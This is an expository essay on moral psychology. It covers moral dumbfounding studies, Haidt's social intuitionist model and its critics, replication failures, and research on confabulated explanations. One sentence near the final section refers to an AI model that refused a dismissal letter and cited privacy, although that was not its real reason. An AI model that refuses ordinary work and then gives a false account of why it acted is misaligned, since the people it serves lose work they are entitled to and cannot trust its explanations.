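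A correlation can't show whether perceived risk leads people to condemn an act, condemning it leads them to see risks in it, or disgust leads to both. Disgust is a serious alternative explanation because in five of the six stories it correlated more strongly with condemnation than risk did. For the cousins, disgust had a correlation of 0.80 with wrongness and 0.66 with risk. Those figures imply that holding disgust constant reduces the correlation between risk and wrongness from 0.61 to about 0.18, while holding risk constant reduces the correlation between disgust and wrongness only from 0.80 to about 0.67.

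Royzman and colleagues found nearly the opposite. This may be partly because they asked about gagging and nausea, whereas Stanley and colleagues asked people how disgusted they were. People also say they are disgusted by corrupt politicians, so a rating of disgust may partly be a moral judgment.

Separate evidence suggests that condemning an act can produce beliefs about harm. In *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition*, Gray, Schein and Ward (2014) studied reactions to acts with no obvious victim, such as covering a Bible with feces or having sex with a corpse. They found that people implicitly perceive harm in these acts, and they argue that moral judgment in general rests on perceived harm. But people seem to infer harm from wrongness quickly and automatically, so their belief in the harm could result from the judgment. Royzman and colleagues accept that this may have happened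 with some of their own students, but reply that the students sincerely held those beliefs and so still had reasons. This is a good answer to the claim that people have no reasons, but it leaves open whether those reasons influenced the verdict.

Much also depends on how widely one defines harm. In a reply on the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, defenders of a rival theory accuse Gray and his colleagues of a "bait-and-switch," complaining that Gray's papers stretch harm to cover groups, institutions and even spiritual matters. With a definition that wide, almost anything people condemn could probably be described as harmful.

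Stanley and colleagues ran an experiment on 636 people to try to settle the direction of causation. Some read three ways the act could have done harm, such as the contraception failing or the family finding out. Others read three neutral ways events could have gone differently, such as the cousins travelling in Switzerland. On a wrongness scale from 1 to 7, the harm group rated the cousins' act 5.04 on average, and the neutral group rated it 4.57. For the cannibal story, the averages were 6.46 and 6.11. Both differences are about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is usually considered small.

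So people do take risk into account when someone points it out. But the neutral group, which wasn't told about any risks, also condemned the acts, and the experiment can't show why. These experiments also didn't ask anyone for reasons, so they didn't identify any dumbfounded people whose reasons could be checked. A complete account based on risk would also have to explain why these risks matter so much. As Stanley and colleagues note, driving sober to the grocery store puts other people at some risk too, and nobody condemns it.

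### The surfing competition

McHugh and colleagues think Royzman's team were too quick to credit people with reasons. They give an example in which John suggests a swim to his friend Pat, who says no because getting changed, dried and washed is too much effort. John agrees, and adds that a surfing competition is on, so the place will be packed. "Yeah exactly!" says Pat. Pat has endorsed the crowds as a reason for staying away, but he had turned down the swim before anyone mentioned them.

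Someone might condemn Julie and Mark out of a gut feeling and later agree that their relationship will probably suffer. Royzman's filter would remove her from the count of dumbfounded people because she has a reason. McHugh and colleagues proposed removing only people who both endorse a reason and have stated it themselves.

They tested this online with 110 people. Participants first chose between the two statements about breaking norms, then read the story, rated it, and typed a reason for their rating. After some counterarguments, they saw the version of the critical slide that let them admit they couldn't think of a reason. Finally, they answered the two questions about harm. Twenty people chose "can't think of a reason." Royzman's filter left 14 participants, none of them dumbfounded. The new filter left 52, of whom eight were dumbfounded.

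Two later studies, with 111 and 502 people, added a consistency test. In each cell below, the first number is how many people said they couldn't think of a reason, and the second is how many were left after the filter.

| Who is removed | 110 people | 111 people | 502 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 of 110 | 21 of 111 | 88 of 502 |
| Anyone who endorses a harm-based or norm-based reason | 0 of 14 | 2 of 20 | 9 of 84 |
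| Only people who endorse such a reason and also stated it | 8 of 52 | 9 of 61 | 52 of 294 |
| The same, but a harm-based reason must also be applied consistently | Not tested | 10 of 73 | 69 of 345 |

Whether the eight people in the first study count as dumbfounded depends on how one defines dumbfounding. All eight must have endorsed at least one of the two reasons, since nobody who endorsed neither was dumbfounded. They agreed that the siblings would suffer for what they did, or that breaking a moral norm is wrong in itself, but they hadn't typed that reason when asked and later said they couldn't think of one. To Royzman and colleagues, these people have reasons, but to McHugh and colleagues they don't, or at least nobody has shown that they based their judgments on those reasons.

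The surfing example shows that people may endorse a reason they didn't act on. They may also have acted on a reason they didn't state, because they had only one box to type in. Someone who wrote "it's disgusting" might also have been worried about the relationship. The other 12 dumbfounded people in that study had both typed a reason and endorsed it, yet a few screens later they said they couldn't think of one. (The coders accepted even "it's just wrong" as a norm-based reason.) These people seem a lot like the students who dropped their reasons when the interviewer told them that no harm had occurred.

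McHugh and colleagues argue that social pressure can't be the whole explanation because no interviewer was in the room. But the slide told participants that Julie and Mark's behavior "did not harm anyone" and then asked how there could be anything wrong with it. A reader can take that as an instruction to leave harm out just as easily as a listener can. McHugh and colleagues also find it odd that people would stubbornly keep a judgment to avoid appearing stubborn. This objection isn't very strong, because people can keep their verdict while giving up their reasons to seem cooperative.

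The researchers' main evidence for their own filter comes from people who chose "There is nothing wrong." In the first study, Royzman's filter removed 12 of these 22 people because they had endorsed a reason to condemn the siblings, though they hadn't condemned them. The new filter removed only one. In the largest study, Royzman's filter removed 66 of 125 and the new filter removed seven. This shows that endorsing one of these reasons doesn't commit anyone to condemning the act, perhaps because they think adults are entitled to take risks with their own relationships. But removing people who see nothing wrong doesn't hide any dumbfounding.

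### Boxing and rugby

McHugh and colleagues argue that if a principle guides someone's judgments, that person should apply it to other cases too. They defined the harm principle as the view that it is wrong for two people to do something together that may cause harm. In the two later studies, they asked participants to rate two people who do something that could harm either of them. They also asked whether boxing and contact team sports such as rugby are wrong. Of the 111 people in the smaller study, only one endorsed the harm principle, stated it, and condemned all three activities. Harm-based reasons therefore removed hardly anyone from the count, which is why the number of people left in the table goes up.

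This test is too strict. Hardly anyone believes that every risky activity is wrong. Someone can worry about Julie and Mark without objecting to rugby, because they may think that danger to a family is worse than a broken collarbone, or that sport is worth some risk. The participants seem to have made such distinctions, since they answered the general question more leniently just after thinking about boxing or rugby. McHugh and colleagues concede that people may hold narrower harm principles. A fairer test would ask about other acts that endanger a close family relationship for one evening's fun.

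### Reasons for the rule

Some critics think dumbfounded people have reasons the interview never addresses. The anthropologists Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, draw on long fieldwork in Madagascar. People there call incest *loza*, meaning calamity, and expect it to make crops fail, canoes overturn and children die, even if the couple didn't know they were related. Astuti and Bloch told a few people a story about siblings separated at birth who later meet and sleep together. The listeners said the two were not at fault, but that terrible misfortune would still strike their families.

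When the anthropologists asked why incest has such effects, people were stumped. Their many answers restated the need for the taboo and satisfied neither them nor the anthropologists. Astuti and Bloch think this is because incest calls into question much more than what two people did. If brothers and sisters may sleep together, the rules that make someone a father, a sister or an elder start to look like mere conventions, and people can't imagine living without those rules. Astuti and Bloch suggest that the students in Virginia were similarly stumped because the interviewer asked about Julie and Mark, while the students were troubled by the thought of a society that allows such things.

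Astuti and Bloch didn't run the interview in Madagascar, and they have no direct evidence of what the American students were thinking. But their interpretation fits a finding by Royzman and colleagues, who asked students why they thought breaking a moral norm was wrong in itself. About 71% of the reasons these students gave concerned bad consequences in general. This could explain why students kept mentioning inbreeding after the interviewer had reminded them about the contraception. Perhaps they were explaining why there is a rule against incest, and took it for granted that the siblings had broken it. Inbreeding would still be a reason for the rule even though Julie and Mark used two forms of contraception.

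The original interviewers dismissed disgust as a reason, but people may sincerely believe that an act is wrong because it is disgusting. Haidt's later moral foundations theory treats purity as a moral concern in its own right, and its questionnaire asks whether disgusting acts are wrong even when they harm nobody. Royzman and colleagues point out that a student who agreed with that item would have had a reason by the theory's own standards, yet the interviewer would have dismissed it. They make the same point about students who counted as dumbfounded because they still refused to drink the juice after hearing that the cockroach in it was sterile. Not wanting an unpleasant experience is a good reason to refuse a drink.

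In *Unfounded dumbfounding* (2018), Guglielmo likewise argues that harm and purity undermine the evidence for dumbfounding. But critics who agree that people have reasons can still disagree about what those reasons are, as they do about purity. In *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* (2022), Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues found about nine meanings of the word "purity" in the research literature. They think talk of purity rests on what a culture sees as harmful.

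Norm-based reasons are the hardest to assess, because "incest is wrong" may be the rule that led someone to a verdict, or just the verdict in more general words. Sometimes a rule clearly has content beyond the verdict. When Royzman and colleagues gave 26 students the story about cleaning a bathroom with the national flag, the seven or so who condemned it talked about respect for the nation's history and what the flag stands for. With incest, people often say only that it's wrong. In the study of 53 students, those who made such unsupported declarations were more likely to say, four weeks later, that breaking a moral norm is wrong even when it harms nobody, which suggests that many of them were expressing a general view. McHugh and colleagues answer that stating the content of an intuition isn't the same as giving a reason for it. Both views could be right, since a person can hold a general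 rule without being able to support it.

### What is left of dumbfounding

Across the three online studies by McHugh and colleagues, 605 of the 723 participants endorsed a harm-based or norm-based reason, and 84% of those 605 said on the critical slide that the act was wrong. Among the 118 who endorsed neither, only 28% said it was wrong. Similarly, ten of the 14 students without a reason in Royzman's study didn't condemn the siblings. People who lack a reason to condemn Julie and Mark mostly don't condemn them, as rationalists would expect.

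An intuitionist can reply that people reached a verdict first, and that it led them to endorse reasons that suited it. That is possible for the questions about harm, which people answered after judging the siblings, but less plausible for the statements about norms, which they chose between before reading the story.

Of the 723 participants, 129 said that the act was wrong but that they couldn't think of a reason. All but 11 of them endorsed a reason when the researchers suggested one. Those 11 are 1.5% of the sample, close to the 1.9% that Royzman and colleagues found, but Royzman's team concludes that dumbfounding hardly exists, while the other team concludes that it is real. Some of the 11 may have clicked carelessly, and others may have had a reason, such as purity, that neither set of questions covered.

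So people who condemn the siblings for no reason at all are probably rare, perhaps one or two in a hundred. Far more people would accept a reason if they saw it but can't produce one when asked. That is a real limitation, and it is most of what dumbfounding studies measure. But it isn't strange that these people keep their judgments, since someone who still believes the siblings will suffer has no need to change her mind just because she lost an argument.

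Neither side has shown what produced the judgments. The people in these studies may have condemned Julie and Mark because they expected harm, or they may have felt that the act was wrong and found the expected harm an easy reason to agree with, as Pat did with the surfing competition. Asking them more about their reasons won't show which happened. Researchers would have to change the reason and see whether the judgment changes, as the manager in the dismissal-letter example did by replacing the word "leech." Stanley and colleagues came closest to this, and their list of possible harms moved the average rating by less than half a point.

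## The social intuitionist model and its critics

Haidt published the social intuitionist model, his account of what produces moral judgments, in 2001, years before most of these studies. He treated dumbfounding as one piece of evidence among many, so the doubts about the Julie and Mark interviews weaken the model but don't refute it. Much of his other evidence came from research on first impressions, attitudes and persuasion rather than morality.

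### The six links

The model has six processes, which Haidt called links. Suppose two close friends, Nina and Omar, hear that a man they know, Robert, has reported his colleague Sam for drinking before work. Sam drives a school bus.

1. Intuitive judgment. Nina feels at once that Robert did a rotten thing to a colleague. Omar feels at once that he did the right thing. Neither of them is aware of working it out.
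2. Post hoc reasoning. Omar asks Nina what was so bad about it, and she looks for arguments that support the view she already has. She comes up with two: Robert never spoke to Sam first, and Sam has a family to feed.
3. Reasoned persuasion. Nina tells Omar that Sam began drinking when his wife died. Omar pictures Sam alone in his kitchen and starts to feel that Robert was cruel. Haidt thought that arguments usually persuade people in this way, by setting off a new intuition in the listener.
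4. Social persuasion. Omar likes Nina, and seeing how angry she is makes him think worse of Robert, whatever her arguments are.
5. Reasoned judgment. Later, on her own, Nina reasons that she would want someone to report any other driver who drank before work, and that being Sam's colleague gives Robert no excuse for keeping quiet. She concludes that Robert was right, even though it still feels like a betrayal.
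6. Private reflection. Nina imagines her own daughter on Sam's bus and feels a jolt of fear. She now has two conflicting intuitions, and the fear wins.

The two friends end up swapping sides, which seldom happens in real life. Haidt thought that links 1 to 4 account for most moral judgment. He expected reasoned judgment mainly when the initial intuition is weak and the person has plenty of spare mental capacity. Someone who reasons their way to a conclusion against a strong intuition usually still has the intuition, just as Nina still feels that Robert betrayed Sam. Private reflection matters most when two intuitions are about equally strong. People then go back and forth, building a case for each, and stop when one side "feels right."

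A real argument would cycle through links 1, 2 and 3 several times, first in one friend and then in the other. If either friend began without a strong feeling, Haidt expected their views to move closer together. If both felt strongly, each would mostly provoke the other into finding more arguments, and they might end up further apart than they started.

Haidt meant the model to describe how people make moral judgments, not to recommend that they judge this way. He cited work by Jonathan Baron showing that people who follow their moral intuitions often bring about bad results in public policy and public health, and he hoped that an accurate description would help people avoid such mistakes.

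The other limit is that reasoning does have effects in the model, mostly on other people. Four of the six links involve reasoning, and three of them (reasoned persuasion, reasoned judgment and private reflection) can change a judgment. Nina's remark about Sam's wife may have played no part in her own verdict, but it changed Omar's. If Omar later says that he blames Robert because Sam was grieving, his reason is faithful, even though Nina was rationalizing when she said the same thing.

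### Four reasons to doubt reasoning

Haidt gave four reasons for doubting that reasoning causes moral judgment, starting with how fast people evaluate things. They react to words, faces and photographs of animals within a quarter of a second, and their impression of a stranger after five seconds is almost the same as after watching for much longer. If moral judgment works like other social judgment, most of it should be automatic too. That assumption is open to doubt, because whether Robert betrayed Sam depends on who knew what and who was in danger, which people can't learn from a face.

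He also argued that people engage in motivated reasoning, which means they steer their reasoning towards a conclusion they already want. In one of the experiments he cited, people who expected to discuss an issue with a partner whose views they knew shifted their own opinions towards the partner's before the discussion began. In another, from 1979, students with firm views on the death penalty read research on both sides. They accepted the studies that supported their views and looked much harder for problems in the others. But biased reasoning can still affect a judgment, because a student who finds a flaw in every opposing study may keep a view he would otherwise have given up.

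The third reason was that people construct justifications after judging and mistake them for the causes of their judgments. Haidt suggested that when people have to explain a verdict, they choose a fitting reason from those their culture accepts. In his best example, Kohlberg found that young children often say an act is wrong because the person who did it will get punished. But Turiel found that young children think hitting and pulling hair are wrong whether or not anyone gets punished, so their verdicts don't depend on the reason they give. They may still have been moved by another reason, such as the pain of the child who was hurt.

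Finally, Haidt argued that people's moral behavior follows their emotions more closely than their reasoning. Psychopaths know the rules and understand how their actions hurt others, but they don't care. People with an outstanding record of helping others score no higher than anyone else on Kohlberg's interviews. Patients with damage to a brain area behind the bridge of the nose still know moral rules and can still reason, but they feel very little and make disastrous decisions.

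These last findings are mostly about what moves people to act. Lacewing, in *Expert moral intuition and its development*, objects that Haidt sometimes treats evidence about motivation as evidence about judgment. The brain-damaged patients may even count against Haidt, because by his own account they solve hypothetical moral dilemmas normally. If they can do that with so little feeling, people may not need a flash of feeling to reach a moral judgment. Haidt could answer that the patients are relying on what they learned from having normal emotions before their injuries.

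Haidt replied to Turiel, on abortion, that a correlation between a belief and a verdict is consistent with either one causing the other. The same objection applies to some of his own evidence. To support his reading, he cited the study of harmless but offensive acts in Brazil and the United States, in which whether people said an act would bother them to watch predicted their condemnation better than whether they said it was harmful. Haidt and a colleague, Hersh, found the same when they interviewed conservatives and liberals about sexual morality. Both findings are correlations, so people may expect an act to bother them because they already think it is wrong.

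### Whether the model leaves reasoning out

Saltzstein and Kasachkoff published a critique of the model in 2004. In his reply, *The emotional dog gets mistaken for a possum*, Haidt complained that they had attacked a stripped-down version of it. He rejected three charges as untrue of the real model: that it has no role for reasoning, reduces social influence to compliance, and ignores how people develop.

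The 2001 article mostly supports him. The charge about reasoning leaves out the model's links through which people persuade each other and reflect. On compliance, Haidt had written that other people's judgments often change what someone privately believes as well as what she is willing to say. He had also discussed development at length, including a study of Japanese children who spent a few years in California because of their fathers' jobs. Those who were there between the ages of about 9 and 15 picked up lasting American ways of feeling about friendship. Those who came later could state the American norms but never came to feel them.

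Haidt accepted that he had two real disagreements with Saltzstein and Kasachkoff. The first was over how much moral reasoning people do and what it consists of, and the second was over whether moral knowledge starts from innate ideas or from learning and reasoning. Haidt favored the view that it starts from innate ideas, which a culture then shapes. He cited the anthropologist Alan Fiske's observation that children seem fairly indifferent to fairness until they are about four, and then insist on it even where it is out of place. Fiske took the sudden change as a sign that an ability was maturing, because a rule that parents had been teaching all along should have taken hold gradually.

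Kasachkoff and Saltzstein later argued that dumbfounded answers don't justify Haidt's conclusions about moral reasoning. The later studies of the Julie and Mark story give their argument some support, since neither side in that dispute could show what had caused people's judgments.

### Intuitions that began as reasoning

Pizarro and Bloom (2003), in *The Intelligence of the Moral Intuitions*, agreed with Haidt that many moral verdicts are instant, but objected that earlier reasoning can determine what those verdicts are.

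One way this can happen is through how people interpret a situation. A lecturer angry with a student for missing an exam may feel sympathy as soon as she learns of a death in his family. Someone who finds a phone number in a spouse's pocket may feel jealous or merely curious, depending on what he takes it to mean. Pizarro and Bloom also cite an experiment in which people watched films of factory accidents. Viewers asked to take a detached, analytical attitude showed less bodily distress than viewers told only what the films were about.

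People can also choose what they expose themselves to. In one study, students who took a course on racism with an African American professor ended up with weaker automatic bias against African Americans. People also choose their exposure to avoid emotions. When they know they will be asked to help the person in a film, they prefer to watch an unemotional version.

Neither kind of evidence fully supports the argument. In the accident experiment, the researchers supplied the attitude, so nobody reasoned their way to it. Students do decide which course to take, but they may choose it because it fits their timetable. Pizarro and Bloom's examples from ordinary life support the argument better, such as children in meat-eating families who insist on becoming vegetarians, or people deciding how much to give to charity. They think such questions have no ready-made answers that a gut reaction could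 supply.

Haidt replied the same year in *The emotional dog does learn new tricks*. He has never denied that people can retrain their intuitions, and he recommends it himself. As Lacewing describes it, the disagreement is over whether reasoning is responsible for the change. Critics such as the psychologist Darcia Narvaez say that when people deliberately seek out situations that will change how they feel, they are using reason to guide the change. Haidt replies that they wouldn't need such roundabout methods if reasoning had much influence on its own.

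Haidt has a point about people who are struggling against their feelings, but it works less well for people whose reasoning has already changed how they feel. Suppose a girl decides at nine, after weeks of thinking about how farms treat pigs, that eating meat is wrong. At twelve she sees a plate of bacon and is disgusted before she has thought anything. The disgust causes her to judge that eating it is wrong, as Haidt would expect. If she then says it is wrong because of what happened to the pig, she has found her reason after the judgment, but the same reason led to her disgust.

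Pizarro and Bloom accept Haidt's claim that deliberate moral reasoning is rare, because someone who has once thought carefully about stem cell research can answer every later question about it automatically. But they argue that frequency is a poor guide to importance, since a thirty-second assault can change a person's emotional life.

The philosopher Peter Railton developed a view like this in 2014. He argued that the emotions are part of a system that learns from experience, much as a skilled driver learns to sense trouble before she can say what is wrong. A moral intuition can therefore reflect a good deal of information about what tends to hurt people, even if the person has never put it into words. On this view, failing to explain an intuition isn't evidence that nothing supports it. But people also learn prejudices from experience, so someone who trusts an intuition still has to ask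 what she learned it from.

### Greene's two systems

The psychologist Joshua Greene gives reasoning a more regular part in moral judgment. His dual-process model concerns cases like the bridge story, in which Paul pushes a stranger to his death to save five people. Deontological judgments follow a rule such as "don't kill" even when breaking it would save more lives, while utilitarian judgments favor whatever has the best results overall. As Patil and colleagues (2021) summarize the model, an automatic, emotional system favors deontological judgments and a deliberative system supports utilitarian ones. On this account, people who condemn Paul are mostly going with their first reaction, while people who approve have used reasoning to override it.

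Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, accept that strong evidence supports a role for intuition but deny that intuition explains all moral judgment. They point out that people can give principled justifications for some of their moral judgments but not for others, as Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) had found. If people produced all their justifications afterwards, one might expect them to justify every judgment equally well. Haidt could reply that a culture has ready-made reasons for some judgments and not for others. The better evidence for Greene's side is that people change some of their judgments when researchers ask them to reason consciously.

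If Greene is right about which system supports which judgments, hurrying people should make them less utilitarian. Some experiments have found this, some the opposite, and others no effect. In one, the effect depended on whether killing one person would save five people or five hundred. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, concludes that the evidence is much less consistent than one would think from the studies researchers usually cite.

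*Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* reports that people who thought about their reasons gave more weight to moral rules. This finding is awkward for Greene, who links reflection with considering consequences, and also for Haidt, because thinking about reasons affected the judgments. Haidt's best answer is his 2001 point that making people search for reasons can temporarily change their attitudes. If that happened here, the experiment created an effect that seldom occurs when nobody asks for reasons.

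### Two minutes to think about Julie and Mark

The most direct challenge to Haidt came from Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*. Their first experiment used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people want to say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Paxton and colleagues expected such puzzles to put people in a reflective mood. People who took the test before judging moral dilemmas did give more utilitarian answers, and so did people who reflected more on the test.

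Their second experiment used the sibling incest story that had made dumbfounding famous. After reading it, participants read either a strong or a weak argument that what the siblings did was morally acceptable. A strong argument might be that people probably evolved to find incest disgusting because inbreeding harms children, so the disgust is a poor guide when a couple uses two forms of contraception. Some participants gave their verdict straight away, while others first had time to think about the argument.

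The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one, but only among people who had time to think. We would expect this if they used the time to assess the argument. If people only ever reason like lawyers defending a position, those who condemn the siblings should spend the extra time looking for objections, and the delay should not make a good argument more persuasive.

The result wouldn't have refuted the social intuitionist model. Participants got the argument from someone else, so their change of mind could be an example of reasoned persuasion, which the model includes. The effect of thinking time suggests private reflection or reasoned judgment, but the model includes those too. Haidt only says they are rare, and an experiment that gives people an argument and makes them wait can't show how often they reflect or reason this way in everyday life. Still, Haidt had used the condemnation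 of incest as a prime example of a verdict that people keep after their last argument fails, so an experiment in which a good argument and a short pause softened that verdict would have been a serious problem for him.

The finding has not replicated. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) describes two preregistered replications with Czech students, who had either no time or two minutes to reflect.

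| Replication | Effect of a stronger argument | Effect of argument strength depended on time to think |
|---|---|---|
| 347 students | None found | No |
| 717 students | Very small | No |

Both samples were much larger than the original. The researchers conclude that the effect either doesn't exist or depends on the setting or the people. The experiment with the puzzles has also replicated poorly. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a database of replications, records two further failures to replicate the 2012 paper, from 2018 and 2023. In the 2023 attempt, people who saw the puzzles before the dilemmas were no more utilitarian than people who didn't.

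So critics of Haidt can no longer rely on this paper, but that isn't a success for his model. One argument and two minutes to think about it are not much against one of the strongest taboos people have, and a rationalist could say that the students considered the argument and weren't convinced. Many of them may also have had a reason for objecting that the argument didn't address, such as the danger to the siblings' relationship. In the larger replication, the better argument had a slight effect whether or not people had time to think, which both Haidt and his critics can explain.

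### Right and wrong as learned categories

McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, offer an alternative that doesn't need separate systems for intuition and reasoning. They suggest that judging an act wrong is like sorting anything else into a category. A frequent traveler can quickly sort what to pack from what to leave at home because she has done it many times. In the same way, a child who keeps hearing that hitting is wrong gets better at categorizing it as morally wrong, until she makes that judgment without thinking.

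In this account, people learn particular cases first and general principles later. Someone who has learned that hitting and kicking people are wrong may group the two together as harming people, and eventually arrive at the rule "don't inflict harm." McHugh and colleagues think this rule is a summary of many separate cases, even though it looks like one she has followed all along. If so, someone who cites the rule to explain why she condemned a kick isn't exactly right about the cause, but she isn't making something up either, because the rule describes the experience behind her verdict.

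This leads to a simple explanation of dumbfounding. People get plenty of practice at classifying incest as wrong but almost none at saying why. They often argue about lying or stealing, so they learn the reasons for and against. They hardly ever argue about incest, because everyone agrees that it is disgusting and the subject is dropped. McHugh and colleagues note that a committee handling public petitions in Scotland dismissed a call to legalize incest without discussing it.

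McHugh and colleagues also argue that dumbfounding isn't peculiar to morality. In other experiments, participants had trouble explaining why they had classified an imaginary creature as a cat or as something else. People also tend to believe they understand how things work, and are surprised when they try to explain them and can't. The researchers think this illusion and moral dumbfounding probably have a common source.

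The explanation fits the interviews well, since most of the dumbfounded answers concerned the two taboo stories. It fits the Indian and mixed samples less well, because those participants had the most trouble with the bridge story, and killing is not a subject people tend to avoid. McHugh and colleagues could reply that few people have practiced judging a killing that saves five lives. But an account in which everything depends on a person's history and the context can explain away many results that don't seem to fit, which makes it hard to test.

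They do make some falsifiable predictions. One is that people who are lenient with a friend who steals from work will gradually become more lenient about stealing from work in general. Their explanation of dumbfounding could also be tested directly. Students who have spent a term debating incest in a philosophy class should find it easier to give reasons for their judgment of Julie and Mark than students who haven't, whether or not the debates changed their minds.

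McHugh and colleagues agree with Haidt that most everyday moral judgments are quick, but they attribute the speed to an ordinary skill that people acquire by repetition, whereas Haidt attributes it to moral intuitions that are partly innate. They also reject Greene's link between quick judgments and rules. Someone who has often argued for saving the greater number could come to do so by habit, and an unfamiliar conflict between two rules may require hard thought.

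### Where the model stands

Lacewing writes that moral psychologists no longer much dispute Haidt's claim that quick intuitions produce many moral judgments. Pizarro and Bloom, Greene, and McHugh all accept some version of it.

Whether private reasoning rarely changes a moral verdict is still an open question. Both sides have relied mainly on laboratory experiments, which can show that reasoning sometimes changes a judgment but not how often it does so in everyday life. According to Lacewing, both sides agree that asking people to keep diaries could help, and Haidt accepts that he would have to alter the model if private reflection turned out to be more common than he thinks. Haidt and Kesebir wrote in 2010 that the precise roles of intuition and reasoning "cannot yet be established based on the existing empirical evidence." Haidt was more confident in *Moral Psychology Must Not Be Based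 on Faith and Hope* (2010), a reply to Narvaez, where he called the partnership between intuition and reasoning "far from equal." Clarke, in *SIM and the city*, finds Haidt's case against rationalism plausible but not decisive, which seems closer to the evidence.

The reasons people give for their moral judgments can still be true even if nearly all those judgments are intuitive. Guglielmo (2015), in *Moral judgment as information processing*, distinguishes which facts a judgment responds to from whether people reach it by intuition or deliberation. He describes an experiment by Fiery Cushman in which participants read about Jenny, who is welding in a sculpture class. Versions of the story differed in whether she wanted to burn her partner, whether she believed she would, and whether the partner got burned. Participants' ratings of how wrongly she acted depended on what she wanted and believed,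 and hardly at all on whether the partner got burned.

The experiment doesn't show whether participants reasoned about Jenny or reacted immediately. Either way, someone who said that Jenny did wrong because she meant to hurt her partner would probably be right about why they judged her that way. Haidt suggested that one sign of post hoc reasoning is a verdict that stays the same even when the facts of the story change a great deal. By that test, people's reasons for blaming Jenny do fairly well, at least on average.

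His claim that people mistake their justifications for causes is harder to assess from moral judgments alone, because researchers usually don't know what caused a judgment. The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which researchers controlled the cause and could compare it with the reasons people gave afterwards.

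## When people misreport why they judged

People in the dumbfounding interviews struggled to give any reason. The assistant in the dismissal-letter example cited privacy straight away, but that wasn't why it refused. Unfaithful reasons like this one are fluent but false, which makes them closer to human confabulation and motivated reasoning than to dumbfounding.

### Lying, confabulating and not knowing

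Suppose Grace tells her manager that Tom was selfish to take a week off just before a deadline. She is actually upset because Tom mocked her in a meeting, and she wouldn't have minded if anyone else had taken the week off. If she knows this and blames the deadline anyway, she is lying. If she sincerely believes that the deadline is what bothers her, she is confabulating. If she says she has no idea why his week off bothers her, she is ignorant of the cause, but she hasn't said anything false.

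Motivated reasoning concerns how a person looks for reasons. Grace might search the staff handbook until she finds a rule that Tom did break, against taking leave in a busy month, though she would have overlooked it if a friend had broken it. If she would have let the matter drop had she not found the rule, it helped produce her verdict, so citing it is a partly faithful account of why she judged him. She has still been unfair to Tom. She starts confabulating when she adds, sincerely, that she would have judged anyone the same way.

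Someone who hears only Grace's complaint can't tell which of these is happening. Even researchers who supply the cause themselves, giving it to some people and not others, usually learn only its average effect on the group. It is much harder to show that a particular person's explanation was false.

### Explanations an outsider could have guessed

Most of the classic work on false explanations is about nonmoral judgments. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. In one study, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it, virtually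 everyone denied that it had mattered.

In another study, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him being warm and half saw him being cold, but his looks, accent and mannerisms were essentially the same in both versions. Most students who saw the cold version found these features irritating and said this had made them like him less. They had cause and effect the wrong way round, because his coldness had made them find his accent irritating.

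People also say they were influenced by things that made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. They cut a description of the baby's messy crib from some students' copies. The cut had no detectable effect on how moving students found the passage, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact.

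Such results are easy to overinterpret. In a fourth study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent, among other things. The pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. When asked why they had given an answer, students almost never mentioned the pairs and said things like "My mother uses Tide." But if 10% would have given the answer anyway, the pairs made no difference to about half of the students who gave it, and their stated reasons could well have been true.

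Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain themselves by applying common ideas about cause and effect. Someone who enjoyed a party might say that he liked the people there. He may have just thought about why people enjoy parties and checked that his worst enemies hadn't come, without otherwise looking into his own mind. If explanations work this way, someone who wasn't at the party should be able to explain his enjoyment about as well as he can.

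Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a file about a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied five details: whether she was attractive, had excellent grades, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers rated the applicant in four ways and said how each detail had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed what effect such details would have. The table gives the correlations.

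| Rating of the applicant | Readers' explanations and the real effects | Readers' explanations and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers explained their intelligence ratings accurately, but so did the outsiders, whose guesses correlated at 0.98 with the real effects. It is common knowledge that good grades make a person seem intelligent. On the other three ratings, readers and outsiders made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct explanation is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is better than an outsider's guess. On this view, a person can give a faithful reason without special insight, just because the usual explanation happens to be right.

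The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. Each correlation rests on only five details, so readers could know a fair amount about what influenced them and still produce a figure like 0.11. Critics who reanalysed the study argued that its statistical tests were inappropriate and found evidence that readers had some access to what had influenced them. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively and that cues about what the experimenters expected could explain Nisbett and Wilson's own results. It also objects to treating agreement with outsiders as a sign that people lack access to their own minds. Outsiders may have learned what influences people by noticing what influences themselves, in which case the two groups would agree because both have some self-knowledge.

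Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledged that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions turned out no better than the participants' explanations. They accepted that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that participants may often have been right that something else mattered more. They didn't claim to show that people can never report their mental processes accurately.

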